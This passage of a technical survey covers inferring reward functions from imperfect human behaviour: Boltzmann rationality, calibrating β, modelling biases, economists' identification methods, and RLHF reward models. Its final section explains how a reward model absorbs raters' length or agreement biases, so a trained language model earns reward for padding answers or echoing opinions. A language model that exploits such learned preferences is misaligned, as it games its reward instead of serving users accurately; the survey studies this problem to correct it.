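With γ = 0.1, the agent was so short-sighted that a reward on its second step counted only a tenth as much as one on its first. The best β was almost the same for every reward function, and the fitted model predicted the agent's behaviour closely. It seems paradoxical, then, that the reward function inferred with the fitted model was clearly worse than the one inferred with the true model.

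To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues fixed the agent's true reward function and measured how well a large sample of other reward functions explained its behaviour. They all fitted closely and about equally well, probably because an agent that reacts only to neighbouring tiles seems to wander. A far-sighted model can reproduce the wandering with a low β, but it then predicts much the same wandering whatever the colours are worth. The true model has the agent looking one tile ahead, so an observer using it can learn from the small differences in how often the agent steps onto each colour.

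A close fit therefore supports a reward function only if other reward functions fit worse. With extremal bias, too, the fitted β did about as well as the true model when the candidates differed widely in fit, and worse when they all fitted about equally. An observer can check how much the candidates differ in fit without knowing the true reward, but a wide difference doesn't guarantee that the best-fitting one is right. In the earlier calculation with β fixed at 4, a wrong value for the later reward clearly fitted the short-sighted agent's choices best.

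### Why a high β does more harm than a low one

In these experiments, assuming too high a β greatly increased regret, while assuming too low a β barely did. When the agent was short-sighted, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default observer and the fitted one, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a short proof. Suppose a person makes a choice that is worse than the best one by d. Under the true reward function, the probability of that choice is

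exp(β × value of the choice) / Σ exp(β × value of each option) ≤ exp(−βd)

The inequality holds because the sum in the denominator includes the best option's term, so the denominator is at least as large as that term. After a single mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function therefore falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The driver in the town of one-way streets shows how large the effect is. The driver wants only the bakery but takes the back lane by mistake, losing 2.20 in reward. Under a rival theory in which the back lane is the best of the three streets, this trip has a probability of at least a third at any positive β. Under the true theory, its probability is 16.7% at β = 0.5, so the slip favours the rival by at least 2 to 1. At β = 5 the probability is only 0.002%, and the slip favours the rival by almost 20,000 to 1. The observer would then need a great deal of good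 evidence to return to the true theory.

An observer that assumes too low a β also treats good choices as weaker evidence, so it learns more slowly and stays closer to its prior. This often adds little regret, because a cautious estimate can still identify the right policy. When Ghosal and colleagues measured the squared error in the reward function instead of regret, underestimating β did raise the error.

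They also argue that a low β is harmless when the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward function then has the highest likelihood at any β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and the claim is false in general. Suppose someone values quiet at 0.8 and shade at 0.6, and correctly picks a quiet, sunny road over a noisy, shady one. At β = 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of 55%. A reward function that assigns 0.71 to quiet and −0.71 to shade gives it 80%. The experiments still support the practical advice to guess low.

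### How this fits the theorem about β

The theorem by Skalse and Abate, which the asymmetry seems to contradict, relies on the observer being free to rescale the reward function to make up for a wrong positive β. With that freedom and unlimited data, the wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states explicitly that, for this to hold, the rescaled reward must stay within the size the observer allows.

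Ghosal and colleagues did not allow any rescaling. They considered only reward functions of length 1, meaning that the squares of the four colour values add up to 1. A calculation shows how much this matters. A walker with β = 1 values shade at 0.6 and quiet at 0.8, so the length is 1. Half of the walker's choices are between a shady road and one that differs only in being sunny, and the walker takes the shady road 65% of the time. The other half are between a quiet road and one that differs only in being noisy, and the walker takes the quiet road 69% of the time. With unlimited data, the observer infers these values for shade and quiet:

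| Assumed β | If the reward can be any size | If its length must be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.00 and 4.00 | 0.61 and 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.12 and 0.16 | 0.17 and 0.99 |

In the middle column the ratio is always right, as the theorem implies. In the last column, too low a β does almost no harm, but too high a β makes quiet seem nearly six times as important as shade. With β = 5 and a length of 1, the observer cannot explain why the walker is inconsistent about both quiet and shade, so however much data it has, it treats one preference as weak and accepts a poor fit for the other. A helper who used these values would choose one unit of quiet over two units of shade, although the walker would prefer the shade.

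A prior that favours rewards of a certain size has a similar but weaker effect, which fades as data accumulate. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian method of this kind in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tried every combination of true and assumed β in gridworlds, using four values from nearly random to nearly optimal, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With little data, the method did best with an assumed β below the true one. With more data, the value of β explained more of the differences in performance. Overall, a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate.

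These tests don't contradict the theorem either. Fifteen demonstrations are far from unlimited data, so the prior still affects the size of the inferred rewards. Bajgar and colleagues also measured something different, the gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's probabilities for the truly best action. A learner can get this probability wrong and still rank every action correctly.

In these gridworlds, the prior matched the distribution that produced the rewards, so an exact Bayesian calculation with the true β would give the best predictions on average under a logarithmic score. The advantage of deliberately underestimating β must therefore come from how Bajgar and colleagues scored the results, from the approximations in their method, or from chance. It does not show that assuming too low a β is the right way to reason from little data.

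### People with an assigned goal

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58. A table on the screen showed what each colour was worth, and each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For the demonstrations, they used the arrow keys to steer a circle at six steps a second, and the circle kept sliding in the same direction if they did not press a key in time. For the comparisons, they picked the better of two finished routes, with no time limit. The researchers fitted β to four of the reward functions and tested the observer on the fifth, then repeated this with each reward function held out in turn.

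Calibration reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. It helped most (p = 0.0001) when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent.

An observer that can choose between demonstrations and comparisons also needs β to decide which to request. In simulations where the agent was equally rational in both, comparisons were more informative at low values of β and demonstrations were more informative at high values. A very noisy demonstrator can take any of a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little about the goal, whereas a comparison can offer just two routes that different goals would rank differently. An observer with the wrong β may therefore request the less informative type of feedback as well as misinterpret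 the response.

In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. An observer who assumed 1 for both lost the most from choosing the wrong questions. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable feedback and the observer overestimated β for every type. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, and it lost more from taking them too literally than from choosing the wrong questions.

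The study with people favoured β because many of the mistakes probably came from the time pressure and the sliding circle, and such slips are closer to random noise than impatience or optimism is. Nobody knows the participants' actual biases, so the fitted β could not be compared with a true model. The study therefore shows that a fitted β is better than β = 1 for this task, but not how much a better model of the participants would improve on the fitted β.

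*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) provides some evidence that the form of the model matters for people too. It compared two accounts of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. In one, they add up the reward in each stretch, and in the other, they judge how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. The second account led to better reward functions on data from real people, and no value of β can turn one account into the other.

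### How a bias can reveal a preference

In simulations published in 2021, Chan and colleagues found that an observer can learn more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows the bias exactly. A rational agent may behave the same way under many different reward functions. If a biased agent behaves differently under each of them, an observer that knows the bias can tell which reward function the agent has.

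Suppose an agent without noise chooses between a reward of 1 now and a later reward after four steps, and an observer wants to know whether the later reward is worth 2 or 5. A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.95 waits for anything worth more than 1.23, so it waits in both cases and the observer learns nothing from its choice. An agent with γ = 0.7 waits only for something worth more than 4.16. It takes the 1 if the later reward is worth 2 and waits if it is worth 5, so the observer can infer the value from a single choice.

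The advantage depends on which reward values the observer is trying to tell apart. If the later reward were worth either 1 or 2, the far-sighted agent's choice would show which, but the short-sighted agent would take the immediate reward in both cases.

Chan and colleagues tested the idea in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states. Three of the states carried unknown rewards, which gave 64 possible reward functions. They gave the agent one bias at a time, at many strengths, and told the observer the bias's exact type and strength. The observer then used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward from records of up to 30 of the agent's steps. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength led to better inference than perfect rationality. Fairly strong optimism led to the best inference, followed by acting as if the world were more random than it is, and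 then by Boltzmann rationality with β = 10.

Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with each bias at its best strength, which they selected after seeing the results. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical bias helps.

Their driving simulation shows how the gain arises. A car merges into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead tries to overtake by leaving the road if the weight is high enough.

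| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the weight | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Score of a car using the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Learning the weight exactly would gain log 4, or 1.386. If two of the four weights lead to one manoeuvre and two to the other, seeing the manoeuvre gains log 2, or 0.693. If the split is one to three, it gains 0.562. The first two rows match these figures closely. The third is almost zero because all four weights lead to the same manoeuvre.

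The last two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single reward function. That estimate was poor for the driver who planned furthest ahead, but a car that used it still scored 0.856, where 1 is the best possible. Wrong weights do little harm in the situation where the observer learned them, because good drivers with different weights behave alike there. The extra information matters more when the observer uses the reward function in a new situation.

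Chan and colleagues also proved that a Boltzmann-rational agent can reveal everything about its reward when a rational one reveals nothing. In their proof, one action is worth a whole number θ and the other is worth 0. A rational agent always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. The proof assumes that the observer knows this probability exactly, but a real observer would have to estimate it from the agent's choices. With β = 1, the agent errs about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10, so telling the two apart would take tens of thousands of observations.

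### What the wrong bias costs

In the same simulations, Chan and colleagues also had the observer wrongly assume that biased agents were Boltzmann-rational, both in the random environments and in the driving task. This made inference much worse, by more than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

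Suppose that, in the choice between 1 now and a later reward, the later reward is worth 2 and the agent has γ = 0.7, so it takes the 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 and almost no noise concludes that the later reward is worth less than 1.23, and practically rules out the true value of 2. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, which heavily penalises confident mistakes like this.

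Part of the observer's error came from the choice of β. The observer assumed β = 10 in the random environments, and later experiments by Ghosal and colleagues show how much harm an overestimate can do. A calibrated β would probably have made the observer more cautious and kept it closer to its prior. But the observer would still have missed the extra information that a bias can reveal, because extracting it requires a model of the bias.

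The observer does not even need to have the type of bias exactly right. In one test, the agent ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while the observer thought it discounted the future too steeply. Another test swapped the two biases. In both, the observer did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer may therefore gain a good deal from knowing roughly what is wrong with an agent's planning, but it needs a precise model to do better than it could with a rational agent.

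Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more about their goals. This would help only if the observer knew how short-sighted they were being. If the observer took their choices at face value, the training would make its inferences worse.

### From assigned goals to people's own

In all of these simulations, the observer chose from a short list of reward functions that included the true one, or one very close to it:

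| Experiment | What the observer had to infer | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, gridworlds | Worth of the goal | 64 |
| Hong and colleagues, *Lunar Lander* | Position of the landing pad | 32 |
| Ghosal and colleagues, coloured grid | Worth of four colours, at a fixed overall size | 1,000 |
| Chan and colleagues, random environments | Worth of three states | 64 |
| Chan and colleagues, driving | Weight on speed | 4 |

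Real people may want things that are not on any observer's list of possible goals. An observer who leaves out a real goal repeats the mistake in the earlier walker calculation, where a love of bakeries looked like noise. None of these experiments measures that error together with the error from a wrong behavioural model.

Chan and colleagues used simulated agents instead of people because researchers can't choose which biases a person has, and people have several at once, some of them still undiscovered. They add that researchers can't look up a person's true reward function, and to learn it by asking they would have to assume which biases affect the answers. If that assumption were wrong, the experiment could confirm a false theory.

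Assigning a goal avoids this difficulty, but Ghosal and colleagues write that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They cite a driving simulator where this kind of calibration worked, but expect it to be harder elsewhere. Merker and colleagues instead used simulated feedback to set the high and low values of β in their 2026 method, but those values can only be as realistic as the simulation.

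If an observer using a noise model cannot recover a goal that people were assigned, there is little reason to trust that model to infer goals nobody knows. Recovering the assigned goal is weaker evidence in the model's favour, because the result carries over to people's own goals only if they make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing them. No record of behaviour can establish that they do, since checking would require knowing those goals. The claim that the mistakes are the same is therefore another normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

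Bob, the smoker from earlier sections, shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose he almost never makes a mistake in the coloured-tile game. The observer gives him a high β and then watches him smoke on every break. The game doesn't tempt him the way a cigarette does, so the calibration doesn't measure his addiction. The high β makes the observer even more confident that Bob smokes because he values it.

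## Attempts to learn the bias together with the reward

Calibration on tasks with known rewards gives an observer one number, β. With more data, an observer could try to learn the agent's whole planner in the same way, without deciding in advance which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone is not enough for this, so every such method needs a further assumption. Usually the observer assumes that something stays fixed while something else varies, for example that the agent plans the same way on different tasks, or that an action's immediate reward stays the same when its later consequences change.

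### A neural network in place of the planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network, a value iteration network, imitates the Bellman update. Each pass combines the values of neighbouring squares using adjustable weights and keeps the value of the best action, and ten passes produce a plan. Different weights can, for example, make the network plan as if moves failed less often than they do.

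Because the network is differentiable, the observer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. The observer can therefore adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both at once until the predictions match the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues assume throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases on different tasks. It is also not enough, because an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward function would behave identically in every environment. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

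- The observer knows some of the rewards. It trains the planner on 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The observer trains the planner on 7,000 simulated examples of optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 gridworlds where it knows none of the rewards.

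Each gridworld had 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator: an unbiased one, a short-sighted one, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, one that was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one that was underconfident. Each kind came with and without softmax noise. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging the scores for the two groups of demonstrators gives:

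| Observer's planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network adjusted from an optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

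Of the four networks, the two that learned the planner did best on average. But when the demonstrators were biased but not noisy, assuming optimality worked about as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and that going there and staying earns nearly the maximum reward. Many biases can therefore be ignored in these tasks with little loss of performance.

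The last row shows why they considered the gains limited. For an unbiased demonstrator without noise, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned ones between 86% and 89%. Approximating the planner with a network lowered accuracy more than learning the bias raised it, so the exact planner, which ignored the biases, did better on the noiseless demonstrators than any learned planner. But it failed badly on noisy demonstrators because it assumed too little noise. The comparison does not include an exact planner with a fitted β, which Ghosal and colleagues' later results suggest would have been a strong competitor.

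Shah and colleagues also adjusted the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. The inferred rewards were then almost useless, at 2.6% of the maximum, but this version predicted the demonstrators' moves better than any other. After the walls had changed, it was right about 69% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the network trained on known rewards. The 2.6% score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that everything the network learned was in the planner and none of it in the rewards. This resembles the account in which Bob follows his policy without wanting anything.

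More recent work has not settled whether learning the planner is practical when the agent is a person. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on telling whether such an agent plans badly or has false beliefs.

### How economists separate impatience from preference

Economists call their models of sequential choices dynamic discrete choice models, and they have studied the same ambiguity by counting unknowns. Suppose a town has ten junctions with three streets leaving each. A driver's policy then contains 20 independent probabilities. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in the discount factor, the rewards and the driver's beliefs about where each street leads, even if the observer already knows the reward for one street at every junction.

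The usual solution is to fix most of the unknowns by assumption. Under rational expectations, the agent's beliefs match the real frequencies of events, which the observer can measure. Many researchers then set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95. That leaves 20 rewards to match 20 probabilities. The known reward in each state belongs to an "anchor action". In Lee, Sudhir and Wang's (2026) study of serialised fiction, for example, the anchor action is to stop reading, which is assumed to earn the reader nothing from the story then or later. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

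Some economists estimate false beliefs and unusual impatience instead of assuming they are absent. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) start from an earlier result that, for any discount factor, some reward function fits the choices exactly. They add an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an action has the same immediate reward in two circumstances but different later consequences.

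One of their examples comes from American Medicare drug insurance. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, then paid the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same today whether the total so far is $1,000 or $2,400, but at $2,400 the patient is closer to paying full cost. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead starts earlier.

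In a smaller example, a café's loyalty card earns a free coffee after ten stamps, and the café will close for good after Monday. On Monday, a customer with β = 1 buys a coffee at full price 50% of the time and takes a free one 88% of the time. If going without is worth 0, these rates imply that a paid coffee is worth 0 and a free one 2. The soft value of Monday as a whole, as defined in the maximum causal entropy model, is log(1 + 1) = 0.69 if the customer has no free coffee available and log(1 + e²) = 2.13 if they have one.

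On Friday, the same customer buys a coffee 50% of the time with three stamps on the card and 67% of the time with nine. Friday's coffee is equally good in both cases, so the 0.72 difference in log-odds must come from Monday's value. Buying with nine stamps makes Monday worth 1.43 more, so γ = 0.72/1.43 = 0.5.

The answer depends on the exclusion restriction. If completing a card also gives the customer pleasure worth 0.3, the share with nine stamps rises to 73% and the observer infers a γ of 0.71. Even a correct γ measures only how the customer weighs Monday against Friday. Whether such impatience is a mistake is still a normative question.

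With longer horizons, one exclusion restriction may not determine a single discount factor. In an example with three states, Abbring and Daljord find that discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The agent may care little about a large difference in the future or a lot about a small one, and each discount factor comes with its own reward function. In some simpler problems, including many where the agent only decides when to stop, the answer is unique. A second exclusion restriction can also help, since the true discount factor must satisfy both. Exclusion restrictions can also be tested against data, whereas the unrestricted model can fit any choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) replaces exclusion restrictions with assumptions from economic theory about the shape of the reward function.

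Present bias is harder to estimate. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025, first version 2020), Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov multiply every future reward by an extra factor b, so a reward d steps away has a weight of bγᵈ. Two exclusion restrictions narrow b and γ to a finite set of possible pairs. In simulations, however, the data gave precise estimates of the product bγ but poor estimates of b and γ separately. For example, a reward one step away has a weight of 0.54 whether b is 0.6 and γ is 0.9 or the reverse. The weights first differ at the second step, where they are 0.49 and 0.32 respectively.

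An observer who wants to correct present bias but respect ordinary patience needs a separate value for each. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for preference reversals, or for people who choose to restrict their own future options, for example by locking away savings. Their method also assumes that agents foresee their own bias, so it does not readily cover the naive walker who expected to walk past the donut shop.

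### Separating beliefs from rewards

If the observer knows the reward, it can look for false beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), who assume that a server gains 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Under some further restrictions, they can infer from the directions in which players serve how the players think each serve affects their chances of winning. They attribute the servers' mistakes to distorted beliefs. This works because the rules of tennis supply the goal, which an observer of ordinary life doesn't know.

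An observer who knows neither the bias nor the reward needs further assumptions or data to tell them apart. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, covers firms whose decisions depend on what they expect rivals to do. An exclusion restriction can identify both a firm's beliefs and its payoffs if the observer also has reliable estimates of those beliefs in two situations. An application of this method found evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs. Assuming unbiased beliefs made competition seem to matter less than it did, so the error in the belief model partly distorted the estimated payoffs.

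*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies agents for whom attention is costly. In its simplest case, with no hidden tastes, an observer can infer the cost of attention and part of the reward function without knowing the agent's initial beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Without that knowledge, the observer can infer only some features of the rest of the reward function.

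These questions also apply to newer methods that learn from recorded transitions without modelling the environment. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened next as what the agent expected.

### Watching an agent in several environments

Changing how actions lead to outcomes can reveal parts of the reward function that one environment hides. The two travellers in the earlier ferry example both value boarding at 4 when the ferry turns back on 20% of trips, but a second ferry that turns back on only 10% would tell them apart. The first traveller, who wants to reach the island, values boarding that one at 4.5. If x is the reward for arriving and y the reward for being turned back, an observer who sees the first traveller on both ferries can solve two equations:

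0.8x + 0.2y = 4

0.9x + 0.1y = 4.5

The only solution is x = 5 and y = 0. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward function up to an added constant.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, is about how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The learner first tries all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first stage reached the same regret after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn reached after 100. Mazes with every goal walled off were often useful, because the demonstrator wandered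 evenly around them, which showed that the accessible squares all had the same reward.

The method also transferred better to environments the learner had not seen. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set, the worst-case regret across 1,000 new environments was 0.13 with active selection and 0.24 for a learner that had used only one environment. All the demonstrators were simulated, and the learner knew their entropy-regularised planner and noise level.

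That knowledge is essential. Suppose the first traveller wrongly believes that both ferries turn back on 20% of trips. Boarding then seems worth 4 on each, so the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 4. The two environments now give a unique but wrong solution, x = 4 and y = 4, and the observer concludes that the traveller simply likes boarding ferries and does not mind where they go.

The earlier guarantee still limits the harm, since the helper's regret stays in proportion to the demonstrator's. Suppose a third ferry turns back half the time, so boarding is worth 2.5, and staying in the harbour is worth 3. The traveller still expects to be turned back on 20% of trips, so they value boarding at 4, board, and lose 0.5. A helper using the inferred rewards also values boarding at 4 and loses the same 0.5.

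Observers can also vary the agent instead of the environment. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Yao and colleagues (2024) that watching experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors. The experts must share a reward function for this to work.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also compare several agents with the same goal, but they do not model how each one errs. The observer declares an upper limit ε on each demonstrator's regret. It then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits:

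value of the best policy − value of demonstrator k's policy ≤ εₖ, for every k

Adding demonstrators can't enlarge the set of remaining reward functions. The set still contains the true one as long as every limit is high enough.

In the earlier calculation, the short-sighted agent took the immediate reward of 1 in 94% of its choices, and a regret limit of 3 left the later reward with a present value anywhere from 0 to 4.19. Suppose the observer also sees the choices of a more patient agent with the same goal, which takes the immediate reward 10% of the time and has a regret of at most 0.4. These choices rule out values below 0.56, so the range becomes 0.56 to 4.19. But if the observer had set the patient agent's limit at 0.2, the range would have ended at 3 and excluded the true value of 4.07.

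Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the right one in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low declared limit. In the second, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator exposes the error and has a limit that is almost exact under a reward function that makes the best behaviour optimal. This second situation doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. A loose limit is safe but may rule out very few reward functions.

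The test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The regret of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward function was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy model, the figures were 0.564 and 0.550, because that model treated the demonstrators' frequent mistakes as evidence of what they wanted.

This measure is incomplete, though. A reward function that gave every outcome the same value would score a perfect 0, since no policy could have any regret under it. The results show that the inferred reward function assigns high reward to the best behaviour, but not that it assigns low reward to bad behaviour.

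A second test made that distinction. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score sequences of tool calls. With all five demonstrators, it scored the right answer above a slightly wrong one 75% of the time. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, it did so 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy model and 50% for a constant score.

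Constant reward functions always remain in the set, so the observer needs a rule for choosing from it. Kim and colleagues pick the reward function that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a clearly worse baseline policy, and suggest random behaviour if no better baseline is available. A random baseline would fail for the two agents above. Together they take the immediate reward 52% of the time, slightly more than a random agent would, so the rule selects the lowest permitted value, 0.56. A helper would then always take the immediate reward.

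The limits are also difficult to obtain, since measuring someone's regret requires knowing the reward function. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with loose limits, then tightening them while checking how well the result performs on separate data. That check requires an independent way to recognise good performance.

### Comparing the assumptions

Shah and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and the work on active selection all used simulated demonstrators, whereas the economists often study real choices.

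| Method | What the observer assumes | Data needed | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the planner from known rewards | The agent plans in the same way on all the tasks | Behaviour on many tasks with known rewards, as well as the new ones | Whether the same biases affect goals that nobody assigned |
| Learning the planner from an optimal start | The agent plans consistently and nearly optimally | Behaviour on many similar tasks | Whether a large departure from optimal behaviour is a bias or a preference |
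| Exclusion restrictions on the discount factor | An action has the same immediate reward in two circumstances; beliefs are accurate; the noise distribution and an anchor reward are known | Choices in both circumstances, and how often each outcome follows | Sometimes which of several discount factors is right; always whether impatience is a mistake |
| Several environments | The reward function stays the same and the planner is known | Demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics | Rewards that no observed environment reveals, and mistakes that look like preferences in all of them |
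| Feasible reward sets | The demonstrators share a goal, and the limits on their regret are valid | Demonstrations from people with different strengths, and a limit for each | Which reward function in the set is right |

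## Choice data from human raters and from language models

Developers who train a language model from human feedback face the same problem as the observer of a driver. A rater reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers have also begun to treat the language model itself as the agent and infer a reward function from its choices.

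### Two answers and a softmax

The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, where r is the score:

P(rater picks A) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two actions. Nothing follows the choice, so each answer's Q-value is its reward. Developers normally use one β for every rater and every question, which treats all departures from r as random errors of the same kind.

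Suppose a rater who has time to reflect values an accurate answer 2 more than an inaccurate one and does not care about length. In a hurry, the same rater also leans towards the longer answer, by 0.5 for every extra 100 words. With β = 1, the rater chooses as follows:

| Answer A | Answer B | Log-odds of A | Rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate, same length | 2 | 88% |
| Accurate | Inaccurate, 200 words longer | 1 | 73% |
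| Accurate | Inaccurate, 600 words longer | −1 | 27% |
| Accurate, 200 words longer | Accurate | 1 | 73% |

A reward model that gives 2 points for accuracy and 0.5 for every 100 words matches all four rows exactly, so the rater's entire preference for length becomes part of the reward instead of the noise. A language model trained on these scores gets a higher reward for padding any answer, and more than 400 extra words outweigh a factual error. The same arithmetic applies if the rater prefers answers that agree with their opinions.

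A careless rater with β = 0.5 and no preference for length would pick the accurate answer 73% of the time in each of the first three rows, and the reward model would still rank the answers correctly. Assuming a different β only rescales both values, so it doesn't remove the preference for length. A reward model that could not represent length would treat that preference as noise, but a network that takes the whole answer as input can easily represent its length.

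### A different β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the formula but let β vary. A second language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the answers and the rater's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own coefficient:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

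The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger of two tests, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a pick with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05. With these settings, the formula nearly ignores suspect comparisons.

An example shows why this can succeed where a fixed β fails. Suppose three raters pick the biased answer to a question for every one who picks the correct answer. With a fixed β, the fitted score of the correct answer minus that of the biased one is log(1/3)/β, which is −1.1 at β = 1, −11 at β = 0.1, and negative for every positive β. If the judge gives D = 0.5 to the biased picks and D = 0.3 to the correct one, the difference becomes about +2.6. Reversing its sign would take about twenty biased picks for every correct one.

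Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first piece of information. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, simulated the raters' picks in fixed proportions, trained a reward model on them and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the larger test's 2,900 held-out questions correctly. Afterwards it scored:

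| Correct picks to biased picks | Fixed β = 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the second row, a quarter of the picks were correct, but the model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. The reward model learns to score the biased answer higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to give that answer almost every time, even though only a majority of raters picked it. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly. The smaller test used 205 questions, only 21 of them held out. The new method again clearly beat every fixed β there, but its lead over the untrained model could have been due to chance.

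The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised in more than 85% of pairs, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four biases where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The judge in the larger test was also a small model, and its verdicts on some biases were consistently backwards, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to find and reverse those verdicts. They compared the formula only with fixed and random values of β, so the test does not show whether it improves on training directly on the judge's verdicts.

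An earlier method by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) lowered β for comparisons that seemed difficult, whichever answer the rater picked. Horter and colleagues tested a similar method on the smaller set of questions, with a β that depended only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias. The trained model answered correctly 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed β. With a β that depended on the pick, it answered correctly 54.6% of the time. A β that ignores the pick can weaken a majority's influence on the score but can't reverse it.

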